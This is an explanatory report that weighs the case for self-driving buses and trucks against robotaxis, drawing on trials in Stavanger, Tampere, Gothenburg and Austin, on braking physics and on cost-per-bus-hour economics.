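# The case for self-driving buses and freight trucks over self-driving cars

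## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Self-driving vehicles use cameras, radar, laser sensors and software to steer, brake and respond to traffic as a driver would. The public knows them mainly as cars, especially robotaxis, the driverless cars that companies in some cities hire out by the trip. For about a decade, some transport planners, economists and technology executives have argued that the same technology would do more good in city buses and freight trucks. They reason that if bus agencies and trucking companies no longer paid a driver for every vehicle, the agencies could run more buses and the companies could move goods more cheaply. Both buses and trucks might also crash less often. They conclude that companies and governments should put buses and trucks ahead of cars when allocating engineering effort and public money.

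In an early case for buses, *Are Fully Driverless Vehicles Coming Soon?* (2016), Jarrett Walker, a transit consultant who writes the blog Human Transit, argued that a bus on a fixed route is easier to automate than a car that can go anywhere, and that labour cost is the main limit on how much service a city can run. Quartz's *Forget self-driving cars, we should be focusing on self-driving buses* based its argument on capacity. It cited an estimate of the capacity of buses travelling six feet apart, by Jerome Lutin, a former planning director at New Jersey Transit, and Alain Kornhauser of Princeton University. A commentary in Fortune (2024) urged companies to automate buses instead of taxis, because taxis add to congestion when they drive empty between fares. In *Self-driving buses*, the economist Tim Leunig proposed replacing the driver with a conductor. A June 2026 column in Jewish World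 Review argued for self-driving trucks on the grounds that they would reduce deaths.

In June 2026, the news site Streetsblog USA published a fuller statement, an opinion piece complaining that the industry had used its billions to build "a better taxi". Eran Ofir (2026) signed a nearly identical text, *Autonomous Vehicles Need to Serve More Than Just the People Who Can …*, as chief executive of Imagry, which develops autonomous driving. The piece therefore comes from someone whose company stands to gain if transit agencies agree. Streetsblog's editors, in the site's *Autonomous Vehicles* coverage, are sceptical that such vehicles will do much to reduce car dependence.

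The doubters have little in common. Christian Wolmar, a British transport writer, asked the House of Commons Transport Committee (2023) what would be saved if a person must stay on board. Paul Lynch, writing as president of Britain's bus and coach trade body in *The human factor in the future of driverless coaches and buses*, expects drivers to remain "for a good while yet". A trucker writing for Blaze Media disputes the motives of companies that buy automated trucks. A surgeon whom Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers* calls the rapid spread of autonomous vehicles a public-health imperative, which is a reason to hurry but not to put buses first.

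### Levels of automation and the people who remain

Much of the dispute is about how much human help a vehicle still needs. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sets out the usual scale, which has six levels. At Level 0, a person does all the driving, perhaps with momentary help such as emergency braking. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving, including watching the road, but a person must be ready to take over when it signals. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person, but it works only within certain limits. A Level 5 system would work wherever a competent human could drive.

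Level 4 automation matters most here. A Level 4 system does all the driving within stated conditions. If a part fails or those conditions are about to end, it brings the vehicle to a safe state without human help. SAE International calls this state a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. In one of its examples, a vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. Stopping in the traffic lane can also qualify, but this is more serious for a loaded truck on a motorway than for a small car on a side street.

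The level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do, and no test can establish it. A Level 4 bus on trial with somebody at the wheel is therefore still a Level 4 bus, although its operator saves nothing on wages. The National Academies' *Autonomous Transit* (2024), a specialist review of the technology for American road agencies, wrongly describes Level 4 vehicles as still requiring a human operator, which contradicts the standard it cites. A plan in Cambridge, England, illustrates the difference between Levels 3 and 4. According to BusAndTrainUser's *Autonomous bus trials in Cambridge* (2026), the local partnership has applied for money to upgrade one of its buses from Level 3 to Level 4, so that the bus would pull in by itself if a problem arose.

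The stated conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which engineers designed the system. SAE International gives the example of a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre thirty miles away, by one set route and only in daylight. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep everything else out of their way, so a buyer can learn very little about what a vehicle can do from its level alone.

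Walker's case for buses depends on this point, because a bus repeats its route all day and needs only a small domain. Walker also assumed in 2016 that driverless taxis would need Level 5, but robotaxi companies have since operated Level 4 cars by keeping them inside mapped areas. Buses may still be easier to automate than taxis, but by a smaller margin than it seemed in 2016.

People can stay involved in several ways after the system takes over the driving. A safety driver watches the system from inside the vehicle and can take control. An attendant helps bus passengers and an observer rides in a truck cab, but neither drives. "Driverless" means that nobody on board is responsible for driving, so a bus with an attendant can be driverless. A remote operator sits in a control centre, monitors vehicles and answers their requests for help. In an example from SAE International, a vehicle stops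 for an object in its lane, and a person looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and clears the vehicle to proceed. The system still does all the driving. Somebody who steers and brakes over a wireless link, however, is driving remotely, and a company that needed one such person for every bus would save no labour.

Someone is still responsible for a vehicle that has no human driver. A February 2026 statement on the website of Stanford's internet law centre (Stanford CIS, 2026) rejects the word "driverless", arguing that the companies that develop and deploy the vehicles "are the drivers".

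### Four uses of one technology

The same sensors and software can go into vehicles with very different owners and purposes.

| Use | Who runs it | What it carries | Whose driving it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit bus | A public agency or its contractor | Many passengers at once, on a fixed route | A paid driver's |
| Freight truck | A trucking company or a shipper | Goods, often over long distances | A paid driver's |
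| Robotaxi | A company with a fleet | One person or party per trip, usually | A taxi driver's or the rider's own |
| Privately owned autonomous car | A household | Its own members | A household member's, unpaid |

Bus and truck operators pay their drivers, so automation can save them wages, while a family that buys a self-driving car saves only the time it would have spent driving. That difference alone makes the economics of buses and trucks different from those of private cars.

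Advocates of prioritizing self-driving buses and trucks over cars compare driverless buses and trucks to ones with drivers, and driverless buses to robotaxis on the same streets. To justify the priority, they also need to show that the next million dollars, or the next thousand hours of engineering, would do more good in a bus or truck than in a car, which is a harder comparison. Ofir's piece does not include an estimate of this.

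The comparisons are also easy to confuse, as the legal scholars Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) show in *Regulating Robotaxis*. Automated driving might be safer, serve people who cannot drive and free travellers' time, but those gains come from many kinds of automation and do little to show whether a robotaxi is better than a privately owned automated car. Likewise, a full bus uses less road per passenger than a line of cars even with a driver, so that saving cannot count as a gain from removing the driver.

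The word "bus" is also used loosely in this debate. Ofir's argument is about scheduled routes that agencies are cutting because they lack drivers and money, but the evidence that "this works" comes from short shuttle routes in Atlanta and trials of on-demand vehicles in Oslo and Geneva. Those may be good services, but they are weak evidence that a full-size bus could drive itself on a busy street.

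Sceptics of transit make the opposite mistake when they compare a cheap future robotaxi with a bus that still has a driver to pay. A fair comparison automates both. But one of Leunig's readers replies that operators run large buses partly to spread one driver's pay over many passengers, so without that expense the best vehicle may be a minibus or even a car.

### Public goods and external costs

Supporters of public transport often call it a public good, which in everyday speech means something good for the public. Economists use the term more narrowly, for a good that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else and that nobody can stop others from using. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* explains that street lighting fits this definition because a lamp helps each person who passes equally well.

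A bus seat fails both tests for a public good. The operator can turn away a passenger who has not paid, and a full bus leaves people standing at the stop, as Colin McNickle points out, quoting the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. One more rider on a half-empty bus takes nothing from the others, but Market Urbanism's *Urban[ism] Legend* attributes this to spare capacity, and the operator can still charge a fare. Truck space fails the tests more clearly, because one customer's pallets fill room that another customer cannot use, and the trucking company charges both. The transport writer David Zipper applied the strict definition to transit, and a reply in CommonWealth Beacon's *Is transit a public good?* objected that the definition misses the part transit plays in a city.

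Economists use the term "external cost" for a cost that a road user imposes on others without paying for it, such as congestion or the risk of a crash. An external benefit is one that a person provides to others without being paid for it. For example, someone who takes the bus leaves more room on the road for motorists, and nobody can bill them for it. Cap'n Transit's *The non-excludable benefits of transit use* (2011) locates the public-good element of transit in what other people gain when somebody rides, not in the seat itself.

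Roads without tolls almost inevitably produce external costs. Greg Mankiw's textbook, which Econlib (2013) discusses, lists congested toll-free roads as a resource that is open to all, though each user leaves less of it for others. The kerb is similar. An opinion piece in Streetsblog SF, *We Must Price and Manage the Curb* (2026), points out that a robotaxi sitting in a metered space all morning takes up the space just as a parked private car does, and that cities have long charged both far less than the space is worth.

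The claim is that automating buses and trucks would remove more external cost, or create more external benefit, than automating cars, and that companies neglect the difference because nobody pays them to consider it. This is testable, but even if it is right, favouring buses is only one possible remedy. A city could instead charge every vehicle for the road and kerb space it occupies and let operators decide which vehicles are worth running.

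### Five premises

The full argument for buses needs five claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

The case assumes that removing the driver lowers the cost of running the vehicle, even after the operator has paid for sensors, maintenance, remote operators and any attendant. Ofir treats this saving as obvious. Leunig expects no direct saving, since a conductor in London would earn about as much as a driver, but still favours driverless buses because passengers could board faster and feel safer.

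Agencies must then spend the saving on more frequent service. Walker expects them to, and foresees "explosive growth" in transit if labour stops being the constraint. But a council short of money might keep the old timetable and cut the subsidy. An agency with a larger budget could already run more buses with human drivers.

The case for giving buses and trucks priority requires that a given effort reduce casualties more in those vehicles than in cars, which make up most of the traffic. Showing that automated vehicles crash less than human drivers do is not enough. A good safety record in one type of vehicle also does not carry over to another. The National Academies call a transit vehicle "much more complex" to operate than a passenger car, partly because buses are much larger and operate close to pedestrians.

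Driverless buses must also use less road space than autonomous cars would for the same journeys. Whether they do depends on how many people are aboard the bus and how far the cars travel empty.

The last premise is that the market alone will not serve the public interest. Ofir complains that companies chose to build a better taxi, but that choice could simply reflect what riders will pay for. Showing that the market has failed requires evidence of costs or benefits to people outside the transaction, or of people who need the service and cannot pay for it.

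Two of these premises, the saving on wages and the efficient use of road space, apply most strongly to different routes. The saving on wages per passenger looks largest on quiet suburban routes and before dawn, when one driver serves a handful of people. Road space matters most on crowded corridors, where many passengers already share the cost of the driver. The quiet routes are also where the bus has its strongest rival, since *Regulating Robotaxis* suggests that robotaxis could compete on time and cost with suburban and rural transit that has few riders and long waits. Readers of Human Transit's *Should We Let Public Transit Die?* (2025) disagreed about where driverless buses belong. One held that they suit low-density areas best because they are cheap to run, and another replied that only very busy routes could justify the price of the equipment. An advocate who relies on both wages and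 road space should say which routes the argument is about.

### Why freight is different

Only part of the argument for self-driving buses applies to trucks. Trucks do not serve waiting passengers, so the premise about frequent service does not apply, and a truck takes up about as much road with or without a driver. The case for self-driving trucks therefore rests on cost, casualties and the question of the public interest.

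The companies that own trucks and the firms that hire them would be the first to gain from cheaper trucking. Competition may pass some of the savings on to shoppers, but slowly and in small amounts. Because trucking companies would keep much of the benefit, they already have a reason to pay for the technology, and the case for public money is much weaker than it is for a bus agency that depends on subsidies. The trucker in Blaze Media sees the same incentive and concludes that carriers talk about safety because they want to get rid of drivers. Yet a company that automates to save on wages might still put safer trucks on the road. The public case for driverless trucks therefore has to rest on effects outside the firm, such as fewer crashes, weighed against any extra congestion if lower prices put more trucks on the motorway.

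## How a bus runs without a driver

In April 2026 Norway's road authority approved a bus in Stavanger, a city on the west coast, for service without a safety driver. The bus is an e-ATAK, an electric midibus built by the Turkish manufacturer Karsan. It is 8.3 metres long and carries up to 52 people, many of them standing. Adastec supplies the automated driving system, and the operator Vy runs the bus with Kolumbus, the regional transport authority. According to Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed*, the bus has carried passengers since June 2022. It began on a fairly simple urban route, and since 2023 it has also driven in mixed traffic through signalled junctions and a tunnel about 800 metres long.

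### From the map to the control centre

Engineers first map the route. They drive it with the sensors running and turn the recordings into a detailed three-dimensional model, on which they mark lanes, kerbs, stop lines, crossings, bus stops and traffic lights. Auto24's *Без водія, але з пасажирами* (2026) describes how the manufacturer MAN used a 12-metre electric bus to collect this kind of data on Munich streets in the autumn of 2026, before it carried any passengers.

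The operator then needs permission for that route. In Norway, under a 2017 law on testing self-driving vehicles, the Public Roads Administration requires a safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the bus is safe enough to run there), a risk assessment and operating procedures. All of these are specific to the vehicle and the route, so an operator adding a second route has to do much of this again. Urban Transport Magazine reports that the 2026 approval in Stavanger covers only selected sections of the line.

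On the road, the software has to work out where the bus is, which engineers call localisation. An ordinary satellite fix can be wrong by several metres, enough to put the bus in the wrong lane, and there is no signal in a tunnel. The software therefore matches measurements from lidar, a laser scanner, against the stored map. This matching is also harder in a tunnel, because one stretch of smooth wall looks much like the next. The software fills the gaps by counting wheel turns and measuring the bus's acceleration.

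An earlier service in Trelleborg, in southern Sweden, stopped from November 2022 to April 2023, partly because its small self-driving bus had trouble establishing its position, which made it unsafe in traffic. The Machine Record describes the stoppage in an incident register entry, *Trelleborg's Navya self-driving bus line stopped for about five months*. The bus also had charging problems, and when its maker, Navya, ran into financial trouble, nobody could supply parts or repairs for a long time.

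Perception, the detection of everything that is not on the map, relies on several kinds of sensor because each has weaknesses. Lidar measures shape and distance, radar measures speed well, colour cameras can distinguish a red light from a green one, and thermal cameras detect warm bodies in the dark. The e-ATAK carries all four, according to Bus-News' *Karsan Autonomous e-ATAK begins operations in Norway*. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) reports that the lidar and thermal cameras have done particularly well in Stavanger's frequent fog and rain. A shuttle in a park in Cary, North Carolina, coped less well with weather. It was out of service for parts of its first six weeks, and the National Academies attribute 37% of that lost time to bad weather and only 1% to obstructions on the route.

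The software must also have an exact record of where each sensor sits on the bus, because a lidar unit that has shifted on its mount will misplace everything it measures. After an incident during an October 2025 test drive in Gothenburg, Sweden, Vy asked Adastec whether the bus would be safe to run once it had a new lidar mount. The Machine Record's *An incident with Vy's autonomous bus on Underåsgatan in Gothenburg* lists that question, but the released copy of Vy's report contains no answer from Adastec and no description of what happened.

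Pulling in to a stop takes more precision than driving along a lane. The bus has to stop parallel to the kerb and close enough for someone to roll a pram aboard. As it pulls in, its front corner passes over the pavement and its tail swings towards the traffic. If a delivery van is standing in the bay, the software has to choose between waiting and stopping in the road, where passengers must step down between vehicles.

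The doors are easy to automate, since ordinary buses already have sensors that reopen a door if it closes on an arm or a bag. But a driver also uses judgement, for instance to wait for someone running for the bus, or to hold the brake until a passenger with a walking stick has reached a seat. An automated bus needs interior cameras and software for this, or a rule that makes it unnecessary. Tampere, in Finland, requires passengers on its driverless buses to sit down and wear a seat belt.

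Any bus has difficulty rejoining traffic because it pulls away slowly. If it accelerates at 1 metre per second squared (m/s²), to avoid unbalancing people still finding a seat, it needs 11 seconds and 62 metres to reach 40 km/h. A car already travelling at that speed covers 123 metres in the same time, so it must start at least 62 metres behind the bus, plus a safe following distance, for its driver to avoid braking. Such gaps are rare on busy streets, so human bus drivers signal, edge out and rely on somebody letting them in. Norwegian law requires motorists on slower roads to give way to a bus leaving a stop, but the software still has to judge whether the next motorist will do so.

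When the bus meets a situation it cannot handle, it sends a request to the control centre. In Stavanger, remote operators watch through the bus's cameras over a 5G link, using xFlow, a platform from the Norwegian company Applied Autonomy. The bus also needs their permission to change lanes or overtake, Teknisk Ukeblad reports. If a van blocks the lane, the bus stops until an operator checks the camera feed and approves the manoeuvre. The software then steers around the van.

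Under this arrangement, the bus's punctuality depends on how quickly an operator responds. Olav Madland, chief executive of Applied Autonomy, which sells the platform, told Sustainable Bus that one operator can oversee several vehicles at once, but he didn't say how many. The number affects delays as well as labour costs, because many buses would need help at the same time after a snowfall or a burst water main.

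Advocates rightly stress that buses follow a fixed route. Engineers can test the software at every junction hundreds of times, and the operator can choose streets that suit it or ask the city to move an awkward stop. But a map records only things that stay still, so it helps much less when a cyclist swerves around a pothole.

### Standing passengers and hard braking

People in a self-driving car are seated and usually belted, so the car can brake nearly as hard as its tyres allow without hurting them. On a city bus, some passengers are standing or walking to the door, and a few are old enough that a fall could break a hip. Hard braking can therefore injure passengers even if the bus doesn't hit another vehicle.

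Engineers usually plan for ordinary braking of roughly 1 to 1.5 m/s² where passengers stand. A passenger who is holding a rail and expects the stop can tolerate harder braking, while someone walking down the aisle with a shopping bag may fall under gentler braking. For steady braking, the stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), this gives the following figures, excluding the distance travelled during reaction time.

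| Deceleration | Time to stop from 40 km/h | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² (gentle) | 11.1 seconds | 62 metres |
| 1.5 m/s² (upper end of ordinary braking) | 7.4 seconds | 41 metres |
| 3 m/s² (hard, with standing passengers) | 3.7 seconds | 21 metres |
| 6 m/s² (emergency stop on a dry road) | 1.9 seconds | 10 metres |

Now suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead and the system takes half a second to respond. The bus travels 5.6 metres in that time, and to stop in the remaining 19.4 metres it must brake at about 3.2 m/s², more than twice the ordinary limit of 1.5 m/s². If it kept to that limit to protect standing passengers, it would hit the pedestrian at 29 km/h. Any sensible designer would have the bus brake hard and accept the risk that a passenger falls.

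The harder problem is that the system usually has to act on an uncertain estimate of whether a collision is coming, which improves as the object gets closer. If engineers set it to brake hard on weak evidence, it will sometimes throw passengers about for a plastic bag, but if they make it wait for better evidence, it will have to brake harder when it does stop. Good bus drivers avoid much of this by looking well ahead and easing off early. Automated buses could do the same, and at 40 km/h each extra second of warning would give them another 11 metres in which to slow down. But the software would then have to predict what people are about to do, which is the least settled part of automated driving.

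Early shuttles avoided the problem by going slowly. Norway's transport ministry limited the vehicles in Kolumbus's first self-driving trial, in a business district outside Stavanger, to 12 km/h and six passengers, and required an employee on board who could intervene (masstransit.network, *Kolumbus to operate autonomous bus service in Norway*). The shuttles the National Academies describe in Virginia and North Carolina had top speeds of 10 and 12 miles per hour.

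Passengers can fall even on a slow bus, because they keep moving when the floor beneath them slows suddenly. In February 2020, a shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped abruptly from about 7 miles per hour, and a passenger fell from her seat. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, then suspended passenger service on sixteen shuttles in ten states, all made by the French company EasyMile. Passengers could ride again only after the company had added safety measures, including seat belts. A project in Barkarby, near Stockholm, used the same model and recorded no injuries, according to The Machine Record's *An inattentive driver drove into a Nobina self-driving bus in Barkarby*, although a motorist did run into one of the vehicles.

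Cargo does not have this problem. During the pandemic, Jacksonville, Florida, used shuttles with no attendant on board to carry COVID-19 samples from a drive-through test site to a laboratory.

Tampere has solved the problem for passengers by having them all sit. At 25 km/h, the top speed of its buses, braking at 1.5 m/s² stops a bus in about 20 metres, including a half-second delay, and passengers with seat belts can withstand much harder braking. But seating everyone reduces capacity, and each bus carries at most 12 people, whereas the Stavanger bus has room for 52. Banning standing on driverless buses gives up much of the saving in road space that makes buses attractive on busy streets.

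### Stavanger, Tampere and Gothenburg

Three European cities took different approaches in 2026. Stavanger and Gothenburg used the same bus model, software supplier and operator.

| | Stavanger | Tampere | Gothenburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 8.3-metre midibus for up to 52 people | Small bus for up to 12, all seated | Same model as in Stavanger |
| Route | 2.6 km at first, later with a long tunnel | Line 301, a feeder to tram line 3 | Line 169, through the city centre |
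| Speed | Up to about 40 km/h | At most 25 km/h | 27 km/h just before the collision |
| Safety driver | Not required on approved sections since April | None since 24 June | On board |
| Result | Start of driverless service unconfirmed | Driverless service began | Regulator withdrew the permit; city-centre trial ended |

Trade publications often treated the Stavanger approval as the start of service. *Norway launches autonomous bus operations without safety driver* (Awan, 2026) appeared on 16 April, and *Autonomous public transportation*, in Drones, says that a driverless bus has carried passengers in Norway since that month. Both probably date the start too early. Sustainable Bus reports that in March Karsan aimed to begin driverless operation in Stavanger by the third quarter of the year, and on 22 July Teknisk Ukeblad still expected it "later this month". Even a July start is doubtful,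 because that article drew on a report from early May.

By September, Karsan was advertising more than 250,000 kilometres of autonomous driving and 110,000 passengers, according to Donanım Günlüğü's *Karsan, Elektrikliden Otonoma Gerçek Yol Deneyimini FIAA Madrid'e Taşıdı* (2026). Those totals cover the whole company, so they don't show when buses in any one city began running without a driver. Norway has given its approval, but it is unconfirmed whether or when driverless service began in Stavanger.

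Reports also disagree about who would be on board the Stavanger bus. IAA Transportation's *Unsupervised Autonomous Scheduled Bus* (2026) says the permit removes the need for an attendant, but Teknisk Ukeblad describes a representative of the authorities who helps passengers and handles unforeseen problems without driving. IAA Transportation also calls the person no longer needed a "supervisor", so by "attendant" it may mean the safety driver.

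The Finnish service, in Tampere, is smaller and its start is much better documented. Line 301 runs between Hervantajärvi and Lintuhytti and connects with a tram. *Driverless robot bus* (Tamminen, 2026) explains that the line had operated with a safety driver since November 2025 and that the city announced the driver would leave on 24 June. Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026) reported that day that the change had taken effect. Staff follow the buses from a monitoring centre and can intervene. The buses keep to a set route at low speed and stop, sometimes very quickly, when they detect an obstacle, so the city advises other road users to keep their distance.

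**Gothenburg.** That advice would have been useful a month earlier in Sweden, where a tram ran into the back of an autonomous bus on 25 May, about an hour after the region's transport authority, Västtrafik, opened line 169 to passengers. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* summarises Vy's internal investigation, which the Swedish Transport Agency released in November. An amphibious tour bus was approaching from the other direction, and the safety driver braked lightly. As the tour bus passed close to the centre line, the automated system braked hard and brought the bus from 27 km/h to a standstill in 2.84 seconds. The tram was about 12 metres behind, travelling at 28 km/h, and was still doing about 22 km/h when it hit the bus. Nobody was seriously hurt, though some passengers went to hospital to be checked.

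Those figures imply an average deceleration of 2.6 m/s², well above the ordinary range for standing passengers but far short of a full emergency stop. If the bus slowed evenly, it covered just under 11 metres while stopping, so the tram had about 23 metres to stop. If the tram had braked as hard as the bus, it would have needed half that distance, leaving its driver about 1.4 seconds to notice and react, which is short but feasible. Vy concluded that the tram had probably been following too closely and that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. These conclusions are compatible, because a bus that stops sharply for an oncoming vehicle passing near the centre line will be hit from behind more often than one that does not, whoever is legally at fault.

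The regulator was more concerned with the bus than with the tram. It had withdrawn the permit by 3 July (Ålandstidningen, *Självkörande buss krockade*, 2026). It had already found shortcomings in how the bus drove and in the safety driver's ability to intervene in some situations, and it took the collision as a sign that those risks remained despite the operator's corrections (Staunstrup, *Norge blir först i Europa med förarlös buss*, 2026). The criticism of the safety driver's role is understandable, because someone at the wheel can brake when the system misses a hazard but has very little time to recognise and cancel a stop that lasts less than three seconds.

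Västtrafik later gave up the city-centre trial, though it hopes to continue in another form. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss* reports that the project leader, Per Nyrenius, said traffic in central Gothenburg is too complex for the current technology. Norway's road authority looked at the same accident and decided that it did not change the risk in Stavanger. The two positions are compatible because each permit concerns one route, and approval in one city proves little about the next, even with an identical bus. Gothenburg is the more relevant result for anyone who wants driverless buses on crowded corridors, where the argument that they save road space is strongest.

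### Which city was first

By 22 July, Tampere had been running a self-driving bus without a safety driver for four weeks, in scheduled public transport and ordinary traffic. That day, Teknisk Ukeblad described Stavanger as the first place in Europe to put such a bus on the road, which is wrong if the claim covers buses in general.

Stavanger has a better claim to the first approval of a bus with room for standing passengers, which is a bigger technical step than a 12-seat vehicle at 25 km/h. It can claim the first such service only once that service starts. Tampere claims only that its line is the first in Finland to run remotely monitored robot buses as part of commercial public transport. The city says that trials elsewhere have mostly been pilots or have taken place in restricted areas.

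Munich may be another contender. The dpa-AFX report *Fahren ohne Fahrer* (2026) said an electric bus "without a driver" would carry passengers in regular city traffic there from mid-November. It is a full-size city bus, 12 metres long and larger than either of the others. But the report explains "without a driver" as meaning that the vehicle steers itself, which is also true of a bus with a safety driver at the wheel.

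### The driver's other work

Bus drivers have many tasks besides driving, and an operator that removes the drivers has to reassign those tasks or drop them. Tampere and Stavanger have made different choices.

| Duty | What replaces the driver | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | In Tampere, a ticket machine beside the door | Somebody still has to deter people from riding free |
| Information | Notices on board and a voice link to the control centre | A remote operator may be busy with another bus |
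| Wheelchair access | In Tampere, nothing; in Stavanger, help from the attendant | Ramps, securing the chair, and crowded aisles |
| Keeping order | Cameras, an audio link and an emergency call button | A remote operator can speak but cannot step in |
| Evacuation | Instructions from the control centre, or an attendant | Smoke, panic, and passengers who cannot get out unaided |

Wheelchair access is the most serious gap. Tampere's buses have room for prams but no ramp or wheelchair space, Kaleva reports, so wheelchair users, who depend heavily on public transport, cannot ride them. A driverless vehicle can have a ramp, as the shuttle in Cary did, and the project published how often it opened. Securing the chair is harder where the rules require straps, as on many American buses, because somebody has to fasten them. Many European city buses instead have a padded board that the passenger backs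 the chair against, which works without staff as long as nobody is standing in the space.

Fares are much easier to handle. Many cities already let passengers board by any door and use inspectors to check tickets, so bus drivers there have little to do with payment.

A remote operator is weakest at keeping order and evacuating passengers. Sustainable Bus notes that xFlow includes tools for assisting passengers from the control centre, and the Tampere buses have a continuous audio and video connection. An operator can see a fight, talk to the people involved, stop the bus and call the police. Those measures may deter trouble, but passengers are on their own for the minutes before anyone arrives. Those minutes matter more in a fire, when the operator can open the doors and tell people to leave but cannot carry out a person who has collapsed.

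There is little evidence from actual driverless buses on whether passengers feel safe without staff, as distinct from whether they are safe. A pilot in Phoenix, Arizona, surveyed 30 people who had used an automated ride service. Two-thirds preferred it to a traditional ride, and they rated its comfort, convenience and waiting times more highly, according to the National Academies. But they were taking part in a trial and had booked their rides through an app, so their comfort is a poor guide to how somebody would feel alone with a stranger on the last bus of the night. Leunig's proposal to keep a conductor assumes that making passengers feel safe is worth the cost. Tampere could now test that assumption by comparing evening use of line 301 before and after the safety drivers left.

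### Buses that drive themselves only in the depot

Transit agencies can also automate a bus's movements when it has no passengers. At a depot in Austin, Texas, the transit agency CapMetro has tested a 40-foot electric bus that drives through the yard, brakes for unexpected obstacles and parks under an overhead charger to within centimetres, all with nobody at the wheel. Perrone Robotics fitted its driving system to an existing bus, and the Federal Transit Administration contributed nearly $950,000. METRO Magazine's *CapMetro's Driverless Breakthrough* (2025) describes the project.

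A bus can drive itself more easily in a depot than on a street because the transit agency owns the ground, vehicles move slowly, and the people on foot are employees the agency can train. Precise parking is also useful there, because an electric bus that stops slightly out of line may not charge.

CapMetro expects the main gain to be space. Automated buses could park closer together, with just enough room for staff to walk between them if one has to be moved by hand, and the agency estimates that a yard could hold 50 to 55% more vehicles. A depot for 100 buses could then hold at least 150, so a growing agency might not have to buy a second site. CapMetro also hopes to save six to eight minutes per trip by automating the inspection before a bus goes out. For a depot that sends out 200 buses a morning, that would save 20 to 27 hours of staff time a day.

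These are projections from a trial with one bus. WSP, the engineering firm that worked on the trial, estimates that the benefits would be 3.25 times the costs and expects the investment to pay for itself in eight years. The average bus lasts twelve. The next phase, if it goes ahead, would use three buses that prepare themselves for duty according to the timetable. A driver would still drive each one on its route, so the agency would save on land and yard labour but not on wages for driving in service.

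Engineers can also study false alarms in the yard. When the Austin bus brakes for no obvious reason, analysts replay the lidar recording and can usually find the cause. Nobody is on board, so an unnecessary stop only delays the bus by a few seconds.

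## What removing the driver saves on a bus route

Transit agencies usually measure the cost of a service by the bus-hour, one bus in service for one hour. *The economics of automated public transport* (Tirachini and Antoniou, 2020) estimated this cost for a 12-metre electric bus in Munich at roughly 2019 prices. The driver was the largest item but made up less than half of the total.

| Item | Cost per bus-hour | Share |
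|---|---|---|
| Driver | €15.30 | 42% |
| Vehicle | €11.50 | 32% |
| Energy | €3.70 | 10% |
| Maintenance | €3.50 | 10% |
| Charging equipment | €2.30 | 6% |
| Total | €36.30 | 100% |

An operator pays more than this. Tirachini and Antoniou leave out managers, inspectors and depots. Their driver cost also works out to a gross salary of €2,700 a month spread over about 176 hours, so it excludes the employer's social contributions, holidays and paid time between trips. *5 insights on Automated transport*, a presentation by the consultancy Rebel Group, puts the cost of a bus-hour at more than €100. Including the missing costs would raise both the driver's cost and the overheads, so the driver's share could be above or below 42%.

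*Risk-Aware Planning for Transit Desert Remediation Under Demand Uncertainty* (Khoroshevskaya and Perukari, 2026) uses a US average operating cost of $150 per bus-hour, from the American Public Transportation Association, the industry's trade body. That excludes the cost of buying the bus, which would add about $14 an hour for a $500,000 bus that runs 3,000 hours a year for twelve years. The paper doesn't separate drivers from other staff, but a driver who cost $60 an hour in pay, benefits and paid breaks would account for 40% of the $150.

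Advocates often quote the share of costs that goes to all labour, which is larger than the driver's share. It includes mechanics, cleaners and supervisors, who would still be needed without a driver, and an agency may need more cleaners if nobody on board discourages a mess. In 2025 Walker wrote that American passenger transport costs are mostly labour, as quoted by a reader on Human Transit. Walker's *A Next Step for Autonomous Buses?* (2023), also on Human Transit, makes the stronger claim that the driver alone accounts for most of a bus's running cost in rich countries. On the Munich figures, that is true of a minibus, where the driver accounts for 53%, but not of a standard bus or an articulated one (34%). For other places, Tirachini and Antoniou cite 53% for buses in Japan, 40 to 70% in Singapore and Australia depending on the type of bus, and about a third in Santiago, Chile, where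 wages are lower.

### The saving per hour

An operator that removes the driver takes on two new costs, remote operators and the automated driving equipment. The saving per bus-hour is

S = w − r/n − e

where w is the hourly cost of the driver, r is the hourly cost of a remote operator, n is the number of buses each remote operator watches, and e is the extra equipment and its upkeep, spread over the hours the bus runs.

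Wolmar (2026) says in *The useless bus* that a driver for a bus running 12 hours a day is unlikely to cost much above £75,000, presumably per year. Over 365 days, that makes w about £17.10 an hour. Suppose a remote operator costs £25 an hour and equipment for each bus costs £25,000 a year, or £5.70 an hour. If each operator watches five buses, the company saves 17.10 − 5.00 − 5.70 = £6.40 an hour per bus. If every bus needs its own operator, the company loses £13.60 an hour per bus.

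The break-even number of buses per operator, n, is r/(w − e), which here is 25/11.40, or about 2.2. The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from five buses per operator.

| Assumption changed | Saving per bus-hour | Break-even n |
|---|---|---|
| None | £6.40 | 2.2 |
| One bus per remote operator | −£13.60 | 2.2 |
| Ten buses per remote operator | £8.90 | 2.2 |
| Driver costs £25 an hour | £14.30 | 1.3 |
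| Equipment costs twice as much | £0.70 | 4.4 |
| Attendant at £12 an hour on every bus | −£5.60 | None |

Wolmar's figure of £75,000 for the cost of the driver is probably too low for a big city, though he calls it "relatively generous". Leunig says London bus drivers earn £18 to £20 an hour, not counting employer's costs. But Wolmar's figure would come to £24 an hour if he meant a bus that runs only on weekdays.

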